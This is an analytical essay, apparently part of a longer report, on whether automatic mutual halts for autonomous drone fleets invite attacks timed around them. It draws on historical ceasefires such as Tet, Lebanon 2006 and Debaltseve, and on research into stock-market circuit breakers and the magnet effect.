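By the formula, the chance that the next halt is not harmless is one in three after a single harmless halt, one in ten after eight, and one in twenty after eighteen. The formula assumes that every halt arises in the same way, which is false if Red is staging them. Red can send its motorboats eight times without attacking and then attack on the ninth. The officer's record is then largely Red's work and is a poor guide to the next halt. It must be very hard to treat the ninth alarm as seriously as the first, especially when each one costs money and deprives people of sleep.

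Attackers in Vietnam did something similar on a small scale. After their first assault on the town of Tuy Hoa failed, they waited several days for the defenders to relax and attacked again on 5 February. They entered the western part of the town unnoticed, but the garrison responded quickly once it noticed them, and they took none of their main targets.

### Gaza and Iran, 2025

Israel and Hamas began a ceasefire in Gaza on 19 January 2025. In its first phase, Hamas handed over 33 Israeli hostages, eight of them dead, and Israel released well over a thousand Palestinian prisoners. That phase ended on 1 March, before the two sides had agreed on the next. Israel stopped aid from entering Gaza the following day, but neither side returned to full-scale fighting. Shortly after 2 a.m. on 18 March, Israeli aircraft struck targets across Gaza. Gaza's health ministry, whose count does not separate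 fighters from civilians, reported more than 400 dead within a day. The dead included Issam al-Daalis, the head of the Hamas government in Gaza.

The office of Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said Hamas had repeatedly refused to release the remaining hostages and had rejected every proposal from the American envoy, Steve Witkoff, and the mediators. Hamas said Israel had overturned the agreement, under which the truce would continue as long as the two sides were negotiating its second phase.

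The two sides disagreed about whether the pause was still in force. An automatic halt without an agreed recovery rule would invite the same dispute, and each side could describe its own restart as legitimate. The case is weaker evidence about readiness. Hamas fired no rockets at Tel Aviv until 20 March, but after 17 months of war it may have had little to fire, whether or not it was surprised.

Negotiations can also provide cover for an attack. On 13 June 2025 Israel bombed Iran, two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet in Oman. The strikes killed the chief of staff of Iran's armed forces and the commander of its Revolutionary Guards. Israel said it had to stop Iran from building nuclear weapons, which Iran denied wanting. Iran called the attack a declaration of war, and the meeting never took place. It is unclear how far the coming talks had lowered Iran's guard.

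### Machines that do not take leave

An attacker who picks a truce or holiday hopes the defender will be less ready, decide more slowly and explain away the warning signs. Hanoi exploited low readiness at Tet in 1968, when Thieu had let about half his army go on leave. A holiday would not reduce an autonomous force's readiness in this way, but a halt would. The reduction could also be greater than at Tet, because a circuit breaker that switches everything off makes the whole force unavailable at once.

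Blue's drones could resume within seconds of an order, though, whereas South Vietnam had to find its soldiers and get them back to their units. Most of Blue's delay would therefore come from the people who must give that order. Israel took five hours to go from warning to mobilisation, as long as twenty of Blue's fifteen-minute halts. Calling up an army is a much more serious step than restarting a patrol, and officers on watch would decide faster than a cabinet. But if the restart needs the approval of one senior official, Red can choose an hour when that person is asleep or on a plane. When the first Tet attacks began, Thieu was in bed at a family home in the Mekong Delta and had to deal with them by telephone.

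Officials may also hesitate for political reasons. Dayan and Meir gave up the pre-emptive strike because they feared the diplomatic consequences of firing first. Under a mutual halt, whoever restarts first risks being blamed for breaking it, so Blue's officers might want firm proof of an attack before they act, and they might not get it until the attack has begun. This is a good reason to leave self-defence running throughout the halt, so that only a return to the offensive needs approval.

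Designers could make software discount warnings much as people do, even though it has no pride or reputation to protect. To keep an accident from wrecking a truce, they might require stronger evidence during a halt before the drones classify an approaching craft as hostile. That would make a real attack harder to recognise just when Red is most likely to launch one. The people reading the screens would also remember earlier halts that proved harmless, which could lead them to discount warnings too. They should at least see where the sensors disagree, because a single summary judgement would hide that, much as the official estimate hid the alarm of five out of six Israeli analysts.

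### How often truces end in attack

Tet 1968 and Yom Kippur 1973 are famous because of the attacks. Few people remember the Tet truces of 1966 and 1967, which both sides broke in small ways but which ended without a general offensive, or the years when Egypt held its autumn exercise and did not attack. To learn whether a truce or holiday raises the risk of a major attack, a researcher would have to count those that passed without one as well, and compare the rate of attacks with that in ordinary weeks. No such count seems to exist for surprise attacks between states.

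The closest evidence concerns insurgents and terrorists, and it suggests that holidays can discourage attacks. *Days of Action or Restraint?* (Reese, Ruby and Pape, 2017) found that Islamist militants attacked less often on major Islamic holidays, and argued that they held back because they expected such attacks to lose them public support. That may not apply to an enemy's holiday, because the attacker has no followers who would be offended. It does fit Hanoi's worry about the city-dwellers, who held Tet as sacred as the soldiers did. Egypt and Syria, however, went to war during Ramadan, their own month of fasting.

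The two cases are better evidence of how timing helps an attacker than of how often attackers use it. For Tet the motive is fairly clear, since Hanoi weighed the number of soldiers on leave against the anger that attacking during the holiday would cause. More factors shaped the timing of the 6 October attack. The date suited the cover story of an exercise due to end on the 7th, and the hour was a compromise between Egypt, which wanted to attack at dusk, and Syria, which wanted dawn.

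Villard cites an American intelligence estimate, based on earlier, quieter truces of different lengths in Vietnam, that the enemy could move 3,300 tons of supplies in 36 hours and 14,400 tons in 48, much of it by coastal shipping. By that estimate, a truce one third longer allowed the enemy to move more than four times the cargo. Slightly lengthening an automatic halt could also greatly increase what an enemy can do during it. Red's drones can cross a strait as narrow as Dover's during a fifteen-minute halt, but they would still be 8 kilometres short of the far shore at the end of a ten-minute one.

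## Offensives launched before a ceasefire deadline: Lebanon 2006 and Debaltseve 2015

A coming ceasefire gives both sides a reason to attack before it starts. In Lebanon in 2006, Israel carried out its largest ground offensive of the war in the last 60 hours before the ceasefire took effect, and gained almost nothing. In eastern Ukraine in 2015, Russian-backed forces attacked the town of Debaltseve for a similar period before the ceasefire deadline, then kept fighting for three days after it and captured the town.

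### Lebanon, August 2006

Israel had been at war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, since 12 July. After four weeks its troops held only a strip of southern Lebanon, and Hezbollah was still firing rockets into northern Israel. On 9 August the Israeli cabinet met to consider a much larger invasion, up to the Litani River. According to The Jerusalem Post, a general told the ministers that the troops would need four days to reach their positions, three to four weeks to fight and another week to withdraw. After six hours the ministers approved the plan, but they left the prime minister, Ehud Olmert, and the defence minister, Amir Peretz, to decide whether and when to begin.

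Meanwhile the UN Security Council was negotiating a ceasefire resolution, and Israel disliked the first draft. Olmert gave the army the go-ahead at about 4.30 p.m. on Friday 11 August, and the tanks set off at 8 p.m. Some hours later, by then Saturday in Lebanon, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1701, whose terms suited Israel better than the first draft's. Later that day Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, announced that Israel and Lebanon had agreed to stop fighting at 8 a.m. local time on Monday 14 August. That gave the offensive 60 hours, less than the four days the army had wanted just to get into position.

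The main column of tanks had to cross the Saluki, a steep valley surrounded by hills. It had waited nearby for almost a week, and commanders had twice ordered it forward and then stopped it. According to The Jerusalem Post, Hezbollah knew that this was the only way west and placed at least 100 fighters there with anti-tank missiles. The fighters hit 11 of the 24 tanks. Twelve soldiers died and 44 were wounded before the column got across early on Sunday, about a day before the ceasefire. Two days later it crossed the valley again on its way home. The offensive killed 33 Israeli soldiers. Hezbollah fired about 250 rockets in the last 24 hours of the war, more than on any other day.

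The Winograd Commission (2008), Israel's official inquiry, concluded that the offensive brought no military gains. Olmert told the inquiry that it had pushed the Security Council towards a better resolution, but the commission found it unclear whether the attack had helped. It nevertheless accepted the decision to attack as legitimate, given what the leaders knew at the time. It criticised them because it found no sign that anyone had seriously asked what the army could achieve in 60 hours, or discussed whether to stop once the Council had voted. Olmert's argument could hold only until that vote, because afterwards there was no text left to improve. Most of the fighting in the Saluki came after the vote. Autonomous forces could repeat this mistake if an attack order has no condition that cancels it once its purpose has gone.

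Israel's artillery also fired much more as the deadline approached. Human Rights Watch's *The Impact of Israel's Use of Cluster Munitions in Lebanon* cites a UN estimate that Israel fired 90 percent of its cluster munitions, which scatter small bomblets over a wide area, in the last 72 hours. Those three days were about 9 percent of the war, so the daily rate would have been about 90 times higher than before. That seems too high, because one launcher commander said that his launcher alone had fired rockets carrying about 232,000 bomblets in a single day in early August. If the UN estimate were right, that would be at least half of all the bomblets Israel fired before the last 72 hours. The 72 hours also began well before the Council voted.

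The surge itself is well documented, though. Villagers described it, data from UN peacekeepers support it, and one soldier recalled that "we fired all the munitions we had". Israeli army lawyers replied that the negotiations had not changed operational decisions, because the army considered itself still in combat. Some of the fire was probably a response to Hezbollah's growing rocket attacks, and some of those attacks may have been a response to the Israeli advance. By January 2008, bomblets that had failed to explode on impact had killed 20 civilians.

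### Debaltseve, February 2015

Debaltseve is a railway and road junction between Donetsk and Luhansk, the two main cities held by Russian-backed separatists in 2015. The first Minsk agreement, signed in September 2014, had left it on the Ukrainian side of the line (Jamestown Foundation, 2015). The battle for the town began on 22 January. Small Wars Journal estimates that 5,000 to 8,000 Ukrainian troops faced as many as 19,000 attackers.

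Negotiators reached a second agreement on 12 February, after all-night talks in Minsk. The ceasefire was to start at 00:00 on 15 February. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine Crisis Update* (2015) describes Debaltseve as nearly encircled when the two sides agreed. According to *The Battle of Debaltseve*, by the Ukrainian broadcaster UATV, the attackers had meant to capture the town by the day of the signing and had failed. If so, they had already missed one deadline and had about 60 hours left before the next.

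They missed that deadline too and kept attacking. Ukrainian soldiers told The Independent that only one vehicle in six got out of the town on Monday 16 February. On Tuesday the two sides fought street to street and refused to pull back their heavy guns. The separatists said the ceasefire did not apply to Debaltseve, according to The Moscow Times' *Ukraine Truce Unravels as Battle Rages, Arms Pullback Stalls* (2015). That night the Ukrainians began to withdraw, and the town fell on 18 February. A separatist commander later said the defenders had been hard pressed but never fully surrounded.

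A deadline can therefore hurt a defender who relies on it. Ukraine had reason to hold an exposed position for another two and a half days if the ceasefire would then protect it, but the ceasefire did not. Blue's officers could make the same mistake in the strait by leaving a damaged ship where it is because a halt is due to begin in ten minutes.

### Why both sides may attack

A ceasefire usually freezes the front lines in place. Annan's *Letter dated 21 August 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006) sets out the terms in Lebanon, where neither side could take more territory once the ceasefire began and each had to report immediately which positions it held at that moment. A hill captured at 7 a.m. on 14 August would count as the captor's ground, while the same attack at 9 a.m. would be a violation.

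Suppose Blue and Red are fighting over small islands in the strait and have agreed to stop at noon. Each could seize an island worth 8 points from the other, but would lose 2 points in the assault. If both attack, they swap islands and each loses 2 points.

| | Red holds | Red attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Blue holds** | Blue 0, Red 0 | Blue −8, Red 6 |
| **Blue attacks** | Blue 6, Red −8 | Blue −2, Red −2 |

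If Red holds, Blue gets 6 by attacking and 0 by holding. If Red attacks, Blue loses 2 by attacking and 8 by holding. Blue does better by attacking in both cases, and so does Red. They both attack and end up at −2, although both would have preferred 0. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and fear of losing an island at 11.55 with no time to take it back can lead both sides to attack even if neither is greedy.

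On an ordinary day, the threat of a counterattack restrains both sides. Suppose a counterattack would reduce Blue's payoff by 10. If Red holds, Blue then gains from attacking only if the chance of a counterattack is below 60 percent. That chance might be 90 percent a week before the ceasefire but close to zero in the last hour. The rush may also start earlier. If Blue expects Red to attack at 11:00 whatever happens, it gains little by holding back at 10:00.

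Debaltseve fits the table well because the separatists wanted the junction and kept it. Lebanon fits less well because Resolution 1701 provided for Israel to withdraw in phases, so ground taken on the last day was worth little. Israel also wanted to destroy rocket launchers and kill fighters, and withdrawing would not reverse those losses.

An automatic mutual halt would also take effect at a set time, if only because both fleets need to receive the signal first. If it begins sixty seconds after the trigger and the fleets together fire 500 weapons a minute, they can fire another 500 before they stop. Throughout that minute, both sides would know to the second when the halt begins.

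### Other wars with a deadline

On 11 November 1918, delegates signed the First World War armistice shortly after 5 a.m., and it took effect at 11 a.m. The historian Joseph Persico estimated that there were nearly 11,000 casualties that day, including about 2,700 deaths, though his figures include the hours before the signing. Germany had agreed to evacuate the territory it occupied, so the Allies could soon have taken the places they were attacking without a fight. One American division had more than 300 men killed or wounded taking the town of Stenay, partly because its general wanted the town's baths for his troops. American headquarters had told commanders when to stop but not what to do until then. Many of the casualties seem to have come from attacks that nobody called off, as in the Saluki, rather than from a race for ground.

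In Korea, Chinese forces launched their major attack before the two sides had set a time for the ceasefire. By June 1953 the negotiators were close to an armistice. South Korea's president, Syngman Rhee, opposed it and released about 27,000 prisoners whose fate the talks had just settled. On 13 July Chinese forces attacked the South Korean troops holding a bulge in the front near Kumsong, both to punish Rhee and to straighten the line before it became permanent. The UN side suffered more than 14,000 casualties, most of them South Korean, and American officers estimated Chinese losses at about 28,000. South Korean counterattacks recovered only part of the ground. The armistice was signed at 10 a.m. on 27 July and took effect twelve hours later, with the demarcation line along the new front.

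In the 1973 war, Israel made most of its late advances after the ceasefire had begun. Early on 22 October the Security Council called for fighting to stop within twelve hours, and the ceasefire took effect shortly before 7 p.m. local time. By then Israeli forces had crossed the Suez Canal but had not surrounded Egypt's Third Army. That afternoon Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had told Israel's leaders that Washington would not protest violently if something happened during the night, while he was flying home. Fighting resumed, and each side blamed the other. Within two days Israeli troops had cut the last roads to the Third Army, trapping about 30,000 men, possibly more. The Soviet Union responded by threatening to send troops, and on the night of 24 October the United States raised the alert level of its forces worldwide, including its nuclear forces.

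The war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 also ended with a rush of attacks before the deadline. At about 6 p.m. in Washington on 23 June, President Donald Trump announced a ceasefire that would begin in roughly six hours, once both countries had completed their "final missions". Israel bombed Tehran heavily that night. Iran fired several waves of missiles, and one hit an apartment block in Beersheba, killing four people. Israel then accused Iran of firing after the deadline, which Iran denied, and sent aircraft to carry out a large reprisal. Trump telephoned Netanyahu, and Israel hit a single radar site instead. Trump complained that Israel had dropped a huge load of bombs as soon as the deal was made, although his announcement had given both sides time for final missions.

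### Whether violence usually rises before a ceasefire

Like Tet and Yom Kippur, these cases can't show how common such attacks are. The best statistical evidence comes from *Bayesian hidden Markov models for latent variable labeling assignments in conflict research* (Williams, Hermansen and colleagues, 2021), which studied ceasefires in civil wars from 1989 to 2018. It used weekly counts of battle deaths in 170 countries to estimate whether each country was in a state of no violence, stable violence or intensified violence. In the model, stable violence means about 4 deaths in a typical week, and intensified violence about 240.

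Williams and colleagues found that violence was more likely to escalate in the two weeks before the week a ceasefire began. For an average country, their coefficients imply that the weekly chance of moving from stable to intensified violence rises from about 0.3 percent to 1.4 percent. The chance that intensified violence stops altogether the following week falls from 9 percent to less than 3 percent. They suggest that the parties fight harder to improve their position before the ceasefire takes effect.

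The chance of escalation is still greater when the researchers use the highest or lowest available death counts instead of the best estimates, but the increase ranges from roughly threefold to fivefold. The number of deaths during intensified violence is less certain, since it rises before a ceasefire in the low counts and falls in the high ones. Williams and colleagues also acknowledge that escalation may help cause the ceasefire, because a bloody fortnight can push exhausted parties to agree to one.

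The study is also too coarse to isolate a 60-hour rush. It doesn't record when the parties announced each ceasefire, and it counts the whole week in which a ceasefire starts as part of the ceasefire. If a truce begins on a Saturday, an offensive on the Thursday and Friday before it may appear in the data as violence during the ceasefire. No published study seems to measure deaths day by day between a ceasefire's announcement and its start across many wars. The claim that deadlines cause a rush is plausible and has some statistical support, but most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

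### Changing the deadline or the lines

A ceasefire that takes effect immediately would leave no interval to exploit, and the United Nations sought one in Lebanon. Resolution 1701 called for Hezbollah to stop all attacks and Israel to stop all offensive operations, both immediately. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Agreement on Time for Cessation of Hostilities in Middle East* (2006) records that when Annan announced the effective time, he added that the fighting should preferably stop at once. Both sides kept fighting for nearly two days after his announcement.

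Armies need time to pass on an order, and a unit that hasn't heard it will look to the enemy as if it is cheating. Drones could receive the order within seconds if the enemy isn't jamming them, so a ceasefire that starts immediately suits them much better. But an immediate start may only make the rush to attack happen earlier. If both sides know that fighting will stop at the moment of signing, they have reason to attack in the days before it, as happened at Kumsong. The side that is winning may also refuse an immediate ceasefire. In November 1918 the German delegate Matthias Erzberger asked for fighting to stop while his government considered the armistice terms, and the Allied commander, Ferdinand Foch, refused.

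Negotiators can instead make late gains worthless by requiring both sides to return to earlier lines. In the islands example, suppose Blue puts the probability of having to hand back the island at *p*. The expected value of capturing it is then 8(1 − *p*), and Blue still loses 2 in the assault, so attacking is worthwhile unless *p* is at least 0.75. If each side thought a promise to restore the old lines had an even chance of being kept, the promise would not stop the rush.

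In October 1973 the Security Council twice told the parties to return to the positions they had held when the ceasefire began on the 22nd. Israel did not withdraw, arguing that nobody could say where those positions had been, and the two sides left the question to later talks on separating their forces. The second Minsk agreement similarly required the separatists to pull their heavy weapons back from the September 2014 front line, but they kept Debaltseve. Drones could record their positions far more precisely than the armies of 1973 could. That would settle part of such a dispute if both sides trusted the records, but returning to earlier positions would not reverse losses such as a sunken ship.

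Another drawback of fixing the line early is that it reduces the pressure to finish the talks, as it did in Korea. In November 1951 the negotiators agreed that the existing front would become the demarcation line if they signed an armistice within 30 days. With little left to gain from attacking, the UN side eased its military pressure, and the Chinese and North Koreans used the month to dig in. The 30 days passed without an armistice, so the demarcation line would again be wherever the front stood at the signing.

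A third possibility is a staged start. Trump's plan in June 2025 was for Iran to stop first and Israel twelve hours later, which would have given Israel half a day to strike an opponent that had already stopped. Neither country followed the timetable.

Stopping both sides together, one sector at a time, would avoid that problem. If ground worth 8 is closed to fighting in five equal stages, each stage puts only 1.6 at stake, so an assault that costs 2 isn't worthwhile. A side that cheats in one stage can also expect punishment in the next. But cheap drones might cut the cost of an assault to 1, and Blue and Red would then need more than eight stages. Forces leaving a closed sector can also move to an open one. At 150 kilometres an hour, Blue's drones would cover 10 kilometres in four minutes, so both fleets might end up fighting over the last open sector.

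## Do traders rush to act before a trading halt? China 2016 and the United States 2020

Investors facing a circuit breaker do not know when trading will halt and can only watch the price approach the trigger. They may sell early for fear of being trapped, and so bring the halt on. Most of the evidence about this "magnet effect" comes from such investors, whereas the armies in Lebanon and at Debaltseve knew the hour at which their ceasefires would begin. In January 2016, a new circuit breaker closed China's stock market twice in four days, and the regulator dropped it. In March 2020, the American market halted four times with much less trouble. The evidence for a magnet effect is stronger in China than in the United States, but in both countries it comes from very few days.

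### Four days in January 2016

The CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, fell 45 percent between June and August 2015. That December the China Securities Regulatory Commission announced a circuit breaker to steady the market, starting on 1 January 2016. A 5 percent move in the index, up or down from the previous day's close, would stop trading in shares and index futures for fifteen minutes, and a 7 percent move would close the market for the day.

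The first trading day under the rule was Monday 4 January. The halt times below come from Jian, Zhu and colleagues' *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, and the reopening times follow from the fifteen-minute rule.

| | 4 January | 7 January |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5 percent, trading stops | 13:12 | 9:42 |
| Trading resumes | 13:27 | 9:57 |
| Index down 7 percent, market closes | 13:33 | 9:58 |

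On 4 January the index took the whole morning session and twelve minutes of the afternoon to fall 5 percent, then about six minutes to fall another 2 percent. On 7 January investors could trade for only about thirteen minutes. The market lost more than 10 percent over the four days, and the regulator suspended the breaker from 8 January. The fifteen-minute halts had given investors time to think, but also to notice that another small fall would prevent them from selling until the next day.

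The United States had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, the first time its own circuit breaker tripped. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the American exchanges wrote for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), trading stopped for half an hour at 2.36 p.m., when the Dow Jones Industrial Average was down 350 points, or about 4.5 percent. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, which closed the market for the day. The industry concluded that the triggers were too low and too close together (China's, 18 years later, were slightly closer), and that the threat of closure may have added to the selling.

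### Why a trader might sell early

Subrahmanyam (1994), in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility*, showed how a circuit breaker could make prices less stable. In the model, some traders must buy or sell within two trading periods for reasons unrelated to news, such as a fund that has to pay its members. A large order moves the price against the trader who places it, so without a circuit breaker these traders split their orders between the two periods. If a halt might cancel the later period, they trade more in the earlier one. Their larger orders move the price further, which makes the halt more likely.

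An invented example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a fund has to sell 100 blocks of shares today. Selling *x* blocks in one session costs it *x*², because each sale lowers the price of the next. Two sales of 50 cost 5,000 in total and one sale of 100 costs 10,000, so the fund would rather split them. Now let *p* be the chance that the market closes before the afternoon, and let every block left unsold cost the fund 400. The expected cost of selling *x* blocks in the morning is

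*x*² + (1 − *p*)(100 − *x*)² + 400*p*(100 − *x*).

For *p* up to one half, this is lowest when

*x* = 100(1 + *p*) / (2 − *p*).

With no risk of closure, the fund sells 50 blocks in the morning. If the risk is 20 percent, it sells 67, and if it is 50 percent, the fund sells all 100. The fund has learned nothing bad about the companies whose shares it sells. But its sales bring the price closer to the trigger, so *p* rises for every other fund in the same position, and they sell more too.

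Investors may also sell because it is risky to own shares that they cannot sell. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this risk, and an earlier draft (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) explains the mechanism in detail. In the model, two groups of investors disagree about how fast company earnings will grow, and the optimists borrow money to buy more shares. While the market is open, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth.

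Once the market closes, an optimist who has borrowed can't sell if the news gets worse, and may be unable to repay the loan. Optimists therefore refuse to hold any shares with borrowed money when the market closes. Pessimists will buy the shares that optimists give up only at a price they consider fair, so the pessimists alone set the price at the trigger, even if they own little of the wealth.

Suppose the optimists value a share at 100, the pessimists value it at 90, and the optimists have 80 percent of the wealth. The price is 98 in an open market and 90 when the breaker triggers, a drop of 8. If the two groups were equally rich, the open-market price would be 95 and the drop only 5. This explains the counterintuitive result in the 2017 draft that a breaker adds more volatility when pessimists have less of the wealth.

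In the 2024 model, the optimists cut their borrowing before the breaker is triggered. As the market nears the breaker, volatility rises sharply, large falls become more likely relative to large rises, and trading surges. Investors as a whole may end up better or worse off, because a halt harms people who trade to spread their risks but can help if much of the trading is irrational speculation.

According to the 2017 draft, a regulator who chooses a trigger using prices from a time without a breaker may also set it too tight. Those prices understate how often the market would hit a 5 percent trigger, because the breaker itself makes falls of that size more likely.

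### Price jumps in China

Jian and colleagues tested for a magnet effect using one-minute data on CSI 300 index futures, contracts whose value follows the index. They asked whether the price became more likely to fall as the index neared the 5 percent limit, whether ordinary volatility rose, and whether there were more jumps, meaning sudden moves too large for ordinary volatility to explain.

They found that the price trend did not accelerate. Even when the index was within one percentage point of the limit, the futures price fell in only about half of the minutes that followed. Ordinary volatility did not rise significantly either.

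Each percentage point closer to the limit raised the chance of a jump in the next minute by about 1.2 percentage points, a large increase given that the average chance was 1.6 percent. Trading volume also rose near the limit, while the quantity of orders waiting at the best prices hardly changed. This fits Subrahmanyam's model, in which traders hurry to trade before a halt, better than it fits a market whose buyers have disappeared.

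The sample is very small, though, with 624 minutes and 10 jumps. Jian and colleagues left out everything after the first halt on both 4 and 7 January because the halt itself might distort the results. This excludes the minutes between the reopening and the closure, which most people have in mind when they cite China as proof of the magnet effect.

Prices might jump in any crash, even without a breaker. To check this, the researchers looked at five trading days in June 2015, when China had no breaker but the index fell by more than 5 percent on two of them. Across the five days, the distance to an imaginary 5 percent limit had no statistically significant effect on price jumps, so the researchers concluded that the breaker was the more likely cause of the January effect.

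This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the estimated effect in June ran in the same direction as in January and was nearly half as large. Judging by the published p-values, chance alone would produce a gap that big between the two periods more than one time in five. For futures on an index of 50 large Shanghai companies, the estimated effect was larger in June than in January.

Jian and colleagues also say that no major economic news came out during the breaker's four days, which is debatable. On 7 January the central bank made its largest one-day cut to the yuan's official rate since August, and a ban on share sales by large shareholders was due to expire the next day. Investors therefore had reasons to sell that morning whether or not they feared a halt.

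Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) also studied these two days in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*. They found that the breaker made prices slower to adjust to new information and contributed to volatility and speculation. They link the magnet effect near the triggers to unequal information among investors and to a mismatch between supply and demand for trades.

### The American halts of March 2020

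The American rule is based on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies. Trading stops for fifteen minutes if the index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and for another fifteen if it falls 13 percent. Only a fall of 20 percent closes the market for the day. As Covid-19 spread in March 2020, the index hit the 7 percent trigger four times in eight trading days.

| Date | Trading stopped at | Lowest point that day | At the close |
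|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index never reached the 13 percent trigger. The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent, and took no view on 20 percent because there were no data. Its main argument is that the index kept falling after each halt and settled at levels unrelated to either trigger. But where the price settles after a halt is a poor test of a magnet effect, which concerns what traders do beforehand. More persuasive evidence comes from 11 March, when the index fell 6.07 percent, close to the 7 percent trigger, and went no lower.

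Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* (2020), interpreted the same events differently. She observed that the price falls were large and seemed to accelerate towards the trigger, and took this as a sign of the magnet effect. She also noted that earlier research had produced mixed results.

Traders tended to hold off on aggressive orders just before the halts, according to *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, a press release that the World Federation of Exchanges issued in May 2022. The federation's researchers compared detailed trade and quote data for companies at the bottom of the S&P 500 and companies just outside it, and found no significant difference between the two groups. They also found that selling pressure eased once trading resumed. The federation represents the exchanges that operate circuit breakers, so it has an interest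 in finding that the breakers work.

Prices can move faster even when traders trade less. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, studied nine halts in six countries in March 2020. Before the halts, price movements sped up considerably and traders began to behave more alike, yet trading volume fell in most cases. One explanation is that buyers withdrew faster than sellers rushed to sell, so a few sales could move the price a long way. This would reconcile Kodres's reading of the price falls with the federation's finding about traders, but it is not the rush that Subrahmanyam describes.

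Chen and colleagues found rising volume instead. According to Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they studied trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility and abnormal trading volume both rose as the market approached the nearest trigger, with volatility rising faster near it. This agrees with their model. However, the MWCB Working Group counted only five days under the current rules on which the index fell by 6 percent or more, all in March 2020. The evidence about behaviour very close to the trigger therefore comes from a single crisis, in which volatility would have been high anyway.

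Li and Yao (2023), in *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, studied the four American halts using difference-in-differences, which compares how one group changes over time with how a comparison group changes. They found that volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased right after trading resumed. But trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. Li and Yao conclude that the halts helped to stabilise the market despite the initial disruption. Their results mostly concern the period after a halt, so they don't establish whether traders rushed to act before it.

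### Why the studies disagree

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Jian and colleagues would have found no magnet effect if they had looked only at the price trend and ordinary volatility, as many earlier researchers did. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) adds that many early studies used daily prices, which can't show what traders do in the last few minutes before a halt. Most studies also concern individual shares or futures, because market-wide halts are so rare, and the rules differ from one exchange to another.

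The American halts of 2020 were a poor test of whether traders rush to sell before a halt. Three of the four came within six minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight. On 16 March the halt came after one second of trading, before most of the companies in the index had completed their opening auctions, so hardly anyone could have seen the trigger approaching and decided to sell. The market fell slowly only on 18 March, when the decline began at about 10.45 a.m. and reached the trigger two hours later.

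China's rule was also harsher on investors who had not sold before a halt. In the United States, an investor who had not sold before the halt at 7 percent could sell fifteen minutes later, and the index would have had to fall another 13 percentage points to close the market for the day. In China, a fall of 2 more points after the first halt closed the market for the day. In the fund example, this means a much higher cost for each unsold block, which leads the fund to sell more in the morning.

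Chen argues that a trigger should be wider in a market whose prices normally move more. China did the opposite, with a 5 percent limit in a market that had fallen that far on two of five trading days in June 2015. The S&P 500 has fallen 7 percent within a day only 16 times since 1962, by the MWCB Working Group's count. If a breaker trips only in extraordinary conditions, prices are rarely near the trigger and investors have less reason to plan around it.

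Differences between investors may also explain why the two countries' experiences differed. Wang and colleagues point out that individuals dominate trading in China, and nobody there had been through a market-wide halt before. American firms regularly rehearsed for halts and seem to have learned from each one in 2020. The market reopened fastest after the fourth, though it also helped that all the shares had already been trading that day. With two days of halts in one country and four in the other, no statistical method can separate these explanations.

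### How far the comparison with war holds

An exchange can stop everyone in its market, but even the American halts did not stop all trading at once. On each of the four days in March 2020, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted its futures manually after hearing on a conference call that the trigger had been reached. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts in total were traded during the four delays. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the public record after the halts had begun, and according to the SEC, they have since made changes to remove the delay.

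These institutions were cooperating, and they had a common trigger and an open telephone line. Blue and Red's trigger is 500 weapons a minute for both fleets together, so if Red paused a minute late, it could fire about 250 weapons at an opponent that had already stopped.

A rush to act before a pause could in one respect be much worse in war than in a market. An investor who sells early lowers the price for others, but they can still wait, and a low enough price attracts buyers, as Li and Yao found after the halts. Nothing similar slows down an exchange of missiles. If Red fires early, Blue has to worry that its own launchers won't survive until the halt, so it has a reason to fire at once even if it hadn't planned to attack that day.

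On the other hand, a market has thousands of traders, and most can ignore the effect of their own orders on the trigger, whereas Red's commander may control half of all the fire in the strait. If Red is planning a strike for dusk, it can make an early halt less likely by keeping its other units quiet until then. If Blue suspects the plan, it can fire more to bring on the halt. Two large opponents may therefore try to control when the halt comes as well as rush to act before it, and market studies offer little guidance on how that would turn out.

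The mechanism in Chen and colleagues' model transfers poorly to war, because fear of being caught by a halt could either calm the fighting or intensify it. The closest military equivalent of borrowed money is probably an exposed position, such as a ship near the enemy's shore. An investor can reduce exposure only by selling, which moves the price towards the trigger, whereas Blue can pull the ship back without firing. But if Blue launches all the missiles it might lose during the halt, the rate of fire rises and the halt comes sooner.

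Subrahmanyam's mechanism survives better because it needs only an action that is worth more now than after the halt. Red's planned strike was worth 10 at dusk, 7 now and nothing if the halt came first, so firing early paid once the chance of a halt exceeded 0.3. That assumed the strike could never go ahead after a halt. Suppose instead that it would still be worth *v* once the halt ended. Waiting is then worth 10(1 − *p*) + *vp*, and for values of *v* below 10, firing now is better only if

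*p* > 3 / (10 − *v*).

If *v* is 4, firing early is better than waiting only if the chance of a halt exceeds one half. If *v* is 7 or more, firing early is never better, however likely the halt. A short halt therefore gives much less reason to rush than a long one, as long as the target will still be there afterwards. A strike on a port might keep most of its value after a fifteen-minute delay, but a surprise attack would not, because Blue's officers would spend that time studying what was coming towards them.

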